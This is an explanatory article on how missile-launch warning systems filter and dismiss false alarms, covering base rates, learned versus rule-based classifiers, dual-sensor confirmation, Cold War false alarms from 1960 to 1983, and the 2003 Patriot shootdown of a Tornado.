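# Machine perception and the dismissal of false alarms in missile-launch warning

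## How a launch warning is raised and stood down

A missile-warning system detects missile launches and reports them while the missiles are still in flight. Most public knowledge of these systems comes from the United States, where infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, radars track the missiles, and crews at several command posts judge what the data mean. A launch warning is a report from these sensors that somebody has fired missiles. Most raw detections have harmless causes, so machines or people have to discard some at every stage. A stand-down is the decision to treat a warning as false and end the response to it.

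Computers did part of this sorting long before machine learning, using filters and thresholds that engineers set by hand. Developers now offer learned perception for the same work, meaning detection or classification by a model fitted to example data. There is no public evidence of a learned system that dismisses nuclear attack warnings on its own, but learned filters are moving into the stages below that decision. Whether they make the warning chain safer depends on where in the chain they are used and how they balance false alarms (warnings with no real launch or threat behind them) against misses (real launches or threats that the system fails to report or wrongly dismisses).

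### From heat to a decision

The main US warning satellites belong to the Space Based Infrared System, or SBIRS. They image the whole surface of the Earth every ten seconds, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, and they respond to any strong source of heat, including explosions, fires and plane crashes. Lawrie and Lomheim (2001), in *Advanced Electro-optical Space-Based Systems for Missile Surveillance*, simulated an infrared scanner looking down on cloud and found that sunlight reflected from high cloud tops could also produce enough clutter to make real targets harder to detect.

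Software filters the data first, and operators never get to judge what it removes. In the simulation, clutter-rejection filters processed each scene, and a threshold then removed every return below a chosen intensity, 6 kilowatts per steradian in one run (a measure of the power a source radiates in a given direction). Raising the threshold removes more clouds but also faint missiles. The real ground stations do similar work. DOT&E's *FY19 Air Force Programs*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a 2019 upgrade that improved suppression of clutter and background so that the system could find dimmer targets.

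Software builds a track from the surviving detections, a series that it attributes to one moving object. According to Microwaves & RF's *SBIRS GEO Satellites Track Missiles Using Infrared Data*, the ground station combines data from several satellites and generates a launch report with the type of missile, its launch point, time and heading, and the predicted point of impact. The first people in the chain then review the report and release it.

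About 25 people work on the operations floor at Buckley, Colorado, according to C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021). In a drill there described in the BBC's *'Sparring in space'*, one operator shouted out each launch with its country of origin and the rest of the room repeated it. When Iran attacked US bases in Iraq in January 2020, its missiles were in flight for about six minutes. The crew passed its warning by telephone in less than half the time that the rules allow, though the Space Force keeps the limit secret. Ayre's Space Force article *Seconds Matter* (2026) describes how timelines on the same floor shrink from minutes to seconds once tracks start to appear.

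*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the command responsible for US nuclear forces. A newer instruction may have replaced it. As a small safeguard in peacetime, the 2011 instruction requires an operator in the part of the system that warns troops abroad to take two separate actions to send a missile message, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis, the site commander may drop the second action. The most routine kind of stand-down happens when a false report gets out anyway. The crew must send a cancellation message at once and announce the cancellation on a voice conference.

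The chain is longer for an attack on the United States itself. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives an unofficial timeline for a Russian strike with long-range missiles. The right-hand column below adds the points where software filters data and where people decide.

| Minutes after launch | Event | Software or people |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellite detects the hot exhaust | Software suppresses clutter and forms a track |
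| 1–4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in a threat | People, working from the software's track |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the President and call in advisers | People |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the President on the threat and the options | People |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; crews confirm the attack | Software updates the predicted targets; people confirm |
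| 10–17 | The President deliberates | The President |
| 17–22 | The Pentagon sends any launch order and missile crews authenticate it | People |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos | Crews have already sent the launch signals |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | |

The radars matter because they detect solid objects, whereas the satellites detect heat. Requiring confirmation of an attack from two sensors that work on different physical principles is called dual phenomenology. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described it as a fundamental design feature that had been in place for many years. On Blair's timeline, though, the President hears of the attack before any radar data arrive. If the data arrive at minute 15, two minutes remain for deliberation. This is close to the estimate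 in Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, which is two to three minutes at best.

Missiles launched from submarines can arrive before this schedule is complete. Sankaran's *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019) gives flight times ranging from 35 minutes down to eight, and in Blair's schedule the President has not yet been briefed after eight minutes. The 1980 system allowed for short flight times by connecting the satellites and the submarine-watching radars directly to four command posts at once, while data from every other sensor went first to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America.

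NORAD is also where the documented stand-downs happen. In the Cold War procedure its command director queried the sensor sites while the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference call, a sequence that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes as routine for foreign launches. Hart and Goldwater list three levels of call. A missile display conference ends when the NORAD commander judges that the data do or do not indicate a threat to North America. If he sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and directs first steps to protect US forces. A missile attack conference adds the President. (The names have since changed: the 2011 instruction speaks of National Event and National Threat conferences.)

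The senators counted far fewer conferences at each higher level. Between January 1979 and June 1980 there were 3,703 routine display conferences, 147 conferences on possible threats to the continent, and four threat assessment conferences. One of those four began when a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a false launch report, and another when the Soviet Union fired four real missiles in a training exercise. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. People ended the alarm at each of these levels, but software had filtered the sensor data before any of the 3,850 conferences at the first two levels began, and no public count exists of what it discarded.

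### Base rates and Bayes' rule

How much should a warning change anyone's mind? That depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which an attack is real, before anyone has looked at the warning. Bayes' rule combines the two. In words: the probability that an attack is real, given a warning, is the share of all warnings that real attacks produce. In symbols, with A for a real attack and W for a warning:

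P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [ P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A) ]

P(A) is the base rate. P(W | A) is the chance of a warning when an attack is real, which is one minus the miss rate, and P(W | not A) is the false-alarm rate.

In *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, Reim reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. Suppose a human or machine reviewer misclassifies only 1 in 1,000 real tracks and 1 in 1,000 false ones. Even this reviewer would pass more false tracks than real ones, with an average of 1.2 false (1,200 × 0.001) and 0.999 real for each real launch. The probability that a passed track is real is therefore 0.999 / 2.199, or about 45 per cent.

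Overall accuracy is close to worthless as a measure of a filter for launch warnings, because almost every track is a false alarm. A reviewer that dismissed every track without looking would be right 1,200 times in 1,201, an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, but would miss every missile. Evaluations need to report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, although misses are hard to count because real launches are so few.

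The base rate of nuclear attack cannot be measured. The commander of the SBIRS crews estimated that they had tracked about 1,000 missiles in 2020, and he could recall one attack on Americans since about 2003, but none of those missiles carried a nuclear warhead. P(A) therefore has to be judged, and that judgement changes with events. In January 2020 the crew at Buckley expected Iran to retaliate for the killing of one of its generals, and when the tracks appeared they immediately, and correctly, believed them. But the same shift in judgement makes a false alarm more convincing in a crisis, when believing it would do the most harm. The other terms also depend on judgement. In Sankaran's account, the Soviet officer who dismissed an alarm in 1983 reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, in effect judging that P(W | A) was low for that warning.

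### Hand-written rules and learned detectors

The conditions in a hand-written rule are explicit. For example, a rule might keep a return if it is brighter than a given value and drop it otherwise. An engineer can read the rule, work out what it will do with an input nobody has seen before, and change it by editing one number.

To build a learned detector, developers collect past detections, label each one as missile or not, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters (thousands of numbers, or many millions) until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then gives any new input a score between 0 and 1. Such a model is attractive because it can pick up combinations of brightness, motion and timing that no engineer would think to write down. C4ISRNET reports on one such filter for missile tracks, trained on real-world data, which marks doubtful tracks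 for an operator to check.

The simplest learned classifier multiplies each measured feature by a weight, adds the results into a total z, and converts z into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). The score is 0.5 at z = 0 and already 0.999 at z = 7. It therefore reflects how far an input lies from the dividing line between the two classes, not how closely the input resembles the training data. A detection unlike any training example may lie far out on the wrong side of that line, and the model will then assign near-certainty to a wrong answer. Large neural networks draw far more complicated boundaries, but ordinary training does not push them to lower the score on unfamiliar inputs either.

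Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that an early-warning model may fail in a real nuclear conflict because no data from one exist, and that its false conclusions may look accurate. This short policy essay contains no experiments, and it slightly overstates the shortage of data. Tests, space flights and regional wars provide plenty of data on single launches, but none exist on a mass nuclear attack or on missile types that an adversary has kept back. Testing has a similar gap. DOT&E noted that the Air Force could not emulate some emerging threats to SBIRS during its 2019 trials.

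Older systems also depended on examples. As early as 1980, the satellites' warning process compared each infrared signature with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet missiles. A crew could in principle check which stored signature had matched and how closely, whereas a fitted model provides no such information unless its designers build in a way to report it.

### Which way is safe?

Engineers call a device fail-safe if a fault in it leads to the less harmful outcome. A railway signal that loses power shows red, so the fault delays a train. In launch warning, both outcomes can be catastrophic. Leaders who believe a false alarm may start a nuclear war, and Lewis points out that a President cannot recall a launch order. If they dismiss a real attack, they lose the half hour in which aircraft could take off and land-based missiles could be launched. Military planners have long taken that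 loss seriously. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) includes a 1968 Strategic Air Command history that favoured firing on warning as the answer to Soviet submarine missiles, and it traces how the option entered official US policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

So a designer has to choose what the system does with a report that it can neither confirm nor rule out. It could escalate, passing the report upwards as real until someone disproves it. This guards best against missing a real attack. But in the eighteen months that Hart and Goldwater studied, it would have sent the White House about two reports of a possible attack a week, all of them false. Leaders would either learn to ignore these reports or one day act on a false one.

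Holding for more evidence makes physical sense because the radars will either detect the missiles or detect nothing. The wait between satellite and radar detection takes up to 14 minutes on Blair's timeline, and it only postpones the choice. If the second sensor is broken or destroyed, the hold has to end in one of the other two defaults.

Dismissal, the remaining option, treats an unconfirmed report as false. The best argument for it comes from the later rows of Blair's timeline, where US submarines begin to launch 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian missiles do, when the first warheads have already landed. A country with such submarines can retaliate without having acted on the warning. Hart and Goldwater warned, however, that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack, and a surviving submarine still needs an order. The case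 for dismissal therefore depends on how much a government trusts that some of its forces, and its means of commanding them, would survive. To a country with that trust, dismissal still looks like the better choice, because a wrong launch would start a war, while a wrong dismissal would lose weapons and perhaps command posts in a war that had already begun.

US practice balances missed launches against false reports differently depending on who is being warned. For troops abroad, the instruction that Hayes analysed accepts a greater risk of false reports in return for speed, because short-range missiles arrive within minutes and a needless run to the bunker does little damage. Under that instruction, a missed launch counts as "mission failure", while a wrongly reported one is only a "false report". Warning of a strategic attack, which goes to the President, must be unambiguous. Both kinds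 of warning come from the same satellites and ground stations, but a filter tuned for one would give the wrong balance of errors for the other.

It therefore makes more sense to set a default for each action than for the whole system. Telling people to take cover causes little disruption and is reversible, so escalation is a suitable default. Calling a conference or starting aircraft engines is more disruptive and can provoke an adversary who is watching, but an officer can still undo it. A missile launch cannot be undone. If a model removes a track at the bottom of the chain, that determines the outcome for all of these actions, because nobody further up learns there was anything to decide.

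A failed sensor can also leave the screen empty, just as it would be if there were no launches. The 2011 instruction therefore requires theater-warning crews to report immediately any change in the system's status that lasts, or is likely to last, more than two minutes. A learned filter needs a similar way to signal that it has stopped working or has received inputs unlike its training data, because otherwise its failures will look the same as an absence of launches.

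### Requiring two sensors to agree

Dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensors must agree, produces fewer false alarms than relying on one sensor, but it doesn't reduce missed attacks. Suppose each sensor errs once in 1,000 decisions, whether or not an attack is real, and, for now, that their errors are independent.

| Rule | False alarms, when there is no attack | Misses, when the attack is real |
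|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both must agree before an alarm | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 in 1,000 |
| Both must agree before a dismissal | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Under the rule for alarms, a false alarm occurs only if both sensors err together (0.001 × 0.001), while an error by either one is enough to miss a real attack. Under the rule for dismissals, an error by either sensor is enough to cause a false alarm, and a real attack is missed only if both err together.

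Confirmation from a second sensor can make a warning much more reliable when real attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one suspicious event in a million is a real attack. By Bayes' rule, a warning from a single sensor is real about once in 1,000 times, while a warning that both sensors support is real about half the time.

A designer could also require the sensors to agree before the system either raises or dismisses a warning, and have it hold whenever they differ. False alarms and missed launches then each fall to one in a million, but about two cases in 1,000 end in a hold, which uses up the time left to decide.

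All of this rests on independence. Write p for each sensor's error rate and ρ for their error correlation, which runs from 0, when there is no linear association between their errors, to 1, when they always err together. The chance that both err on the same case is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 0.001 and ρ at zero, the chance that both sensors err together is one in a million. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 11 in a million, and 0.1 raises it to about 101 in a million. At a correlation of 1, the second sensor adds nothing, and every row of the table shows one in 1,000. Experimenters have measured such correlations for image-recognition networks, but no public figure exists for warning satellites and radars.

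Satellites and radars detect missiles through different physics, so they are unlikely to share some errors. Sunlight on a cloud top does not produce a radar echo, and a piece of old rocket that a radar mistakes for a warhead has no exhaust plume for a satellite to detect. But data from both pass through the same computers, communication lines and crews, and having two kinds of sensor may not protect against a failure there. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment produced false information perhaps two or three times a year, with no outside stimulus. The people who read both displays also share expectations about whether an attack is likely.

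A warning system's design can also remove the independence between its sensors. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, point out that dual phenomenology works only if a command centre can tell which sensor produced which detection. Sensor fusion, the combining of data from several sensors into one assessment, can erase that information. If a single learned model takes in both the infrared and the radar data and returns one score, an officer cannot check one sensor's assessment against the other's.

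## Four false attack warnings, 1960 to 1983

None of the four best-known false attack warnings of the Cold War involved a learned model, but they remain the main evidence of how people dismiss a machine's false warning. In 1960 a sensor misidentified the Moon as an attack, and in 1983 another misidentified sunlight as one. In 1979 and 1980 every sensor worked, but a computer further along the chain reported an attack that none of them had detected. A second sensor can expose either kind of error if its data reach the officers by a separate route.

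### Thule, October 1960

In October 1960, a radar at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack on North America. It was part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of northern radars that had just begun operating. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising Moon. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that people quickly understood the report to be false.

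The radar could mistake the Moon for a missile even though the Moon is about 80 times further away than anything the radar was meant to find. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and an echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. By then the radar has sent many more pulses. If it assumes that every echo belongs to the latest pulse, it will calculate a distance that is far too short. For example, if a radar sends a pulse every 0.04 seconds, an echo that returns after 2.58 seconds arrives 0.02 seconds after the 64th later pulse. The radar then places the object 3,000 kilometres away, where a missile might be. The equipment could make this error without malfunctioning, because its designers had not allowed for an echo from so far away.

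In 1960, warning satellites were still experimental, so NORAD had no second kind of sensor covering the same approach. The evidence against the alarm was political. In the usual account, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York for the United Nations. The Soviet Union was unlikely to attack North America while its leader was there.

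That safeguard was independent of the radar, since a radar fault could not affect where Khrushchev was, but it was also luck. In terms of Bayes' rule, his whereabouts lowered the prior probability of an attack that day but gave no evidence about whether the radar was working. The Archive's account does not give a time in minutes for the stand-down.

### NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack. A later National Security Archive posting puts the total at 1,400 missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles.

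According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, NORAD was testing its 427M computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation crossed into the live warning display. The account corrects newspaper reports from the time that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. Nobody established how the crossover happened. Engineers could not reproduce the error, and NORAD's commander wrote four months later that he could not tell whether a person, a computer or both had made it.

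NORAD was running tests on the live system because it had no separate test computer. Its officers had asked for one, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on an off-site test facility.

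In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Brown reported that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds, because some sensors sent data directly to them, bypassing NORAD's computers. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way.

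The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference, the middle of the three levels of warning call. Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. *November 9, 1979*, a page on Air Force history, gives eight minutes and says the test data flowed for only three. The six- and eight-minute figures may differ because Brown counted from the first alarm to the conference's evaluation, while the longer figure runs from the appearance of the data to NORAD's own assessment that no attack was under way.

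Ten fighters had taken off by then, as had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a President would direct a nuclear war, though neither the President nor the defence secretary was on board. No nuclear-armed aircraft moved. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed NATO allies, attributed the fighters' launch to an earlier alert. According to the 2012 Archive account, which relies here on the political scientist Scott Sagan, there had been no earlier alert.

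The separate sensor paths had worked as intended, so Brown found the episode reassuring on the whole. But the direct sensor feeds were the only independent evidence, because a single set of computers in Colorado fed the screens at all three command posts. An officer at SAC who called the Pentagon to ask whether its warning screen also showed an attack would have heard "yes", but that answer would not have helped confirm the warning.

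The ban on connecting test computers without notice addressed only one of the ways test data could be mistaken for real data. In one case, a radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one and sent it to NORAD. In another, an operator's mistake at Buckley led staff at the satellite station in Australia to set a switch wrongly and transmit test data as live. NORAD recognised both errors and resolved them in its lowest-level conference.

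### NORAD, June 1980

Seven months later NORAD's computers produced a second series of false attack warnings. The first, on 28 May 1980, lasted six seconds. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, and the alternate command post in Maryland showed 9,000. Everyone treated it as an anomaly, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

The alarm on 3 June lasted about half an hour. The timeline below combines Brown's report to Carter, in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), with a NORAD talking paper by Budura, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

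| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
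| 24 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a communications multiplexer, the device that formatted NORAD's results as messages and sent them out. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check that the lines were open. Hart and Goldwater explain that these had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so 000 could become 002, 200 or 220.

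With this line check, a single wrong digit could therefore produce a false attack warning. NORAD could not see the error, because its own screen got its data by another route and nothing in Cheyenne Mountain displayed what the multiplexer was sending. When SAC called about the missiles on its screen, NORAD's crew could say only that they had no sign of any.

The failed chip does not explain every detail. A fault that writes twos in place of zeros could not have produced the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May or the six shown at the Pentagon on 6 June. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The chip is still the best explanation available, but the investigation did not conclusively establish it as the cause.

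According to Hart and Goldwater, officers had three reasons to disbelieve the screens: no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. At one point the Pentagon's display counted 220 land-based missiles, all of which had already landed. The simulation in 1979 had shown a coherent attack, but this time the chip's errors were random, so the screens contradicted one another. Officers could therefore expose the fault by comparing the screens, even though all of them depended on the same computer. They could not have done so if the computer had sent the same wrong number to every screen.

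The sensor feeds were again the separate safeguard, but the northern radars, which watched for land-based missiles, sent their data only to NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, supposedly from those radars, SAC could check the satellite data itself but had to ask NORAD what the radars showed.

The warning lasted 32 minutes, although Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The duty officer still raised the call to a threat assessment conference, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference automatically triggered the takeoff of the Pacific Command's aircraft, which stayed in the air for several hours. Its counterpart near Washington taxied into position and held there, according to a fact sheet forwarded by Brzezinski (1980). The procedures gave duty officers an orderly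 way to escalate, but apparently no equally quick way to record that the machine was broken and should be ignored.

NORAD then added software to catch the error if it recurred, and returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce it. The false missiles reappeared on 6 June. The new software did not stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. About three and a half minutes after the first display, NORAD declared that there was no attack, and the Pentagon's conference ended within four minutes. SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes, by which time the false readings had stopped.

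The failure of that patch is relevant to proposals to train models on past false alarms. Engineers knew exactly what the error had looked like three days earlier on the same equipment, and their check still missed the next one.

NORAD later removed the spaces for missile numbers from the line-check message and added a display of everything it sent out. It also introduced a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message has changed on the way. The check works only if the sender calculates the number before the data reach the faulty part. If a multiplexer calculated it after inserting a stray two, the receiver would get the same result and miss the error. NORAD therefore also added programs that traced each message through every stage of its preparation.

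SAC's procedure changed too. Its duty officer had orders to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Under the new rule, in most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous this had been. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to unleashing nuclear war, and called the order to start engines prudent. In testimony to Congress in 1985, GAO judged that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are more convincing about what happened, since every step SAC took was reversible and a nuclear strike would have required many more people to act after the engines started. But according to the Archive, Sagan objected that a simultaneous Soviet missile test or a serious crisis could have made officers much more willing to believe their screens.

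Brown also told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews would have coped with a real attack if stray data had come first, but they could not answer the question. An enemy who could insert false missiles into the system might not need anyone to believe them, if the false data kept the officers busy looking for a faulty chip.

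Sources disagree about the date of one famous false alarm. Robert Gates, later the head of the CIA, wrote that Odom, a military assistant at the White House, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the President when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The 2012 Archive account dates this to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date looks more likely because that alarm began at about 2:26 in the morning in Washington and 2,200 contains only twos and zeros, though the 250 in the first call does not.

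### How often warnings became serious

Hart and Goldwater counted warning conferences separately for 1979 and the first half of 1980, and their figures show that the number was rising quickly.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
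| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences rose from about four a day to about twelve. Some had nothing to do with missiles, because crews also called a conference when they moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings.

The senators' count of four threat assessment conferences is better than GAO's count of five. GAO includes one on 6 June 1980, but Brown's memo and NORAD's timeline both show that the response that day went no further than a missile display conference.

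Two of those four conferences began with something real in the sky. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the range of possible paths for one of them covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The cause of the other conference, in October 1979, is less clear than the official lists suggest. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, reported that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Two days later Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, wrote that a falling space object was looking less probable as the cause, partly because the software was supposed to tell such objects from missiles. The Senate and GAO reports both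 still attributed the warning to a falling rocket body, which would mean the software had failed to tell it from a missile.

The remaining two threat assessment conferences came from the computer alarms of November and June. Sensor readings or sensor adjustments prompted almost 3,850 conferences in those eighteen months, but only two led to a threat assessment conference. Computer and communications faults led to the same number, although NORAD estimated that such faults occurred only two or three times a year. Two of each is a tiny sample, and NORAD kept no records of these faults before June 1980, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A cloud or a fire has to pass every filter before it can look like an attack, while a simulation or a corrupted message enters after the filters, already in the form of a finished warning. Better detection at the sensor, with or without machine learning,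 would not have stopped either alarm.

### Oko, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow, reported that the United States had launched a missile. They then reported four more, and gave the warning their highest reliability rating. The reports came from Oko, a network of infrared satellites the Soviet Union had put into service the year before. The duty officer was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, and much of what is known about that night comes from his interviews with the journalist David Hoffman, who recounted it in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

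The Soviet Oko satellites viewed the American missile fields from the side. US warning satellites look down on the Earth and have to pick out a rocket's flame against cloud, ground and reflected sunlight. Oko's designers chose very elongated orbits, which carried each satellite almost 40,000 kilometres out and kept it near that height for hours. From there, as Pavel Podvig explains in his 2002 history of the Russian warning system, the satellite viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle, close to the visible edge of the Earth. A rising missile would soon appear against black space, where very little else could be mistaken for it.

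The same angle caused the false alarm. A surface reflects far more light when the light strikes it at a shallow angle and the observer is on the opposite side, which is why a lake glares towards evening. The physicist Geoffrey Forden concluded that on that date, close to the autumn equinox, the Sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected the most sunlight into the satellite's detector. The software mistook the bright patches for rocket engines. As at Thule, the equipment worked as designed, but its builders had not planned for this input.

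The high reliability rating was not further evidence of an attack, because the computers calculated it from the same light. Such a rating can measure only how well a signal matches the patterns the system is built to detect, and bright cloud at that angle matched them well. The four later launch reports did not independently confirm the first, because all five came from one satellite viewing one alignment of Sun and cloud.

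Petrov had two other sources. Operators at Serpukhov-15 saw no sign of a missile in the satellite's optical images, but this was only a partial check because the images came from the same satellite as the warning, looking along the same line. The Soviet ground radars were fully separate, but they could not detect missiles until these had risen above the radars' horizon, many minutes after launch. In the first minutes, they would have detected nothing whether or not there was an attack.

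Petrov had to decide before the radars could show whether missiles were coming. By his own account, he told his superiors about five minutes after the first report that it was a false alarm. He told Hoffman that a real American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he knew the system was new and had faults, and that he had what he called a feeling. The radars later detected nothing, which confirmed his judgment.

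Soviet engineers afterwards compared Oko's reports with those of a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator. This satellite also detected infrared light, so the check did not meet the usual standard of using two different physical principles. It was independent because the satellite was in a different position. Sunlight that a cloud reflects straight towards one satellite misses another in a different part of the sky, so both are unlikely to detect the same glare at once. The check would not help against a fault that both satellites shared, such as an error in the ground software that processed their data.

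### Petrov and the larger salvo

Petrov's task was to assess the satellite data and report to his superiors. He had no launch button, though some popular accounts put one near his finger, and the decision to launch belonged to people several levels above him. Popular accounts also present him as the man who saved the world, but Podvig doubts that the Soviet leaders would have fired on a satellite warning without confirmation from the radars, which would have shown no incoming missiles.

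That is a good argument against the strongest version of the story, but Petrov's judgement still mattered because Soviet leaders were unusually ready to believe in an attack in 1983. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said the agency's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. By 1983 he led the country, and three weeks before the alarm Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. If Petrov had reported the launches as real, leaders who were ready to believe him would have had no evidence against his report for perhaps a quarter of an hour. They would probably have waited for radar confirmation, but nobody can prove that.

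If the screen had shown 500 missiles instead of five, Petrov would have lost his best-known reason for judging the warning false, which was that a real attack would not begin with so few. The same reasoning would then have given him grounds to pass the warning on. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose he thought an attack and a false alarm equally likely when the siren sounded. Suppose also that one real attack in 20 would begin with a handful of missiles, while false alarms are as likely to show a handful as a mass raid. By Bayes' rule, a report of five missiles would lower the probability of a real attack from 50 per cent to 9 per cent, whereas a report of hundreds would raise it from 50 to 66 per cent.

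The small number of missiles reported, five, made the warning look wrong, but that number was partly an accident of the weather. Sunlight on a broader bank of cloud, or a lower threshold in the software, might have produced many more false detections.

The American alarms are the closest available evidence of how officers would have handled a larger salvo. In November 1979 the display showed a full-scale raid, and its size gave officers no reason for doubt because they had trained to expect such an attack. They dismissed the alarm within minutes because they could check satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. At Serpukhov-15 the satellite itself was wrong and the radars could not yet detect incoming missiles, so for several minutes Petrov had no comparable way to check the warning. If Petrov's screen had shown a mass raid, the careful course would have been to hold the warning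 until the radars could confirm or rule out the attack, which would have used up about half the time his government had to respond.

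## People checking a machine's threat report: Patriot in 2003 and a ship report in 2026

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that existing warning systems still rely on human operators to interpret the data, and wants AI to support their judgement rather than replace it. In each of the four Cold War alarms, officers correctly disbelieved the machine's report. These cases are weak evidence that a person will catch a machine's error, because an officer who believed one of those alarms might have started a nuclear war, and there has been no such war to study. Air defence crews make similar judgements with less at stake, and some of them have believed a machine's mistaken report.

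### Two aircraft, 2003

Patriot is a US ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its radar tracks an object, its computer classifies the track, and a symbol on the screen shows the crew the result. In 2003 the classifier followed rules written by engineers instead of using a learned model, so what happened is evidence about how crews treat a machine's classification, not about machine learning.

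On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry published its findings in 2004. The battery had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight towards it. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They queried the track's identity electronically, got no reply, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

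The board found that the classification criteria were far too broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them as the aircraft began its return to the airfield. The board concluded that the criteria should have been tighter and based on the threat known to exist in Iraq. If the system had used a learned classifier, investigators would have had no written criteria to judge. They would have had to test it on many flight paths and record which ones it classified as missiles.

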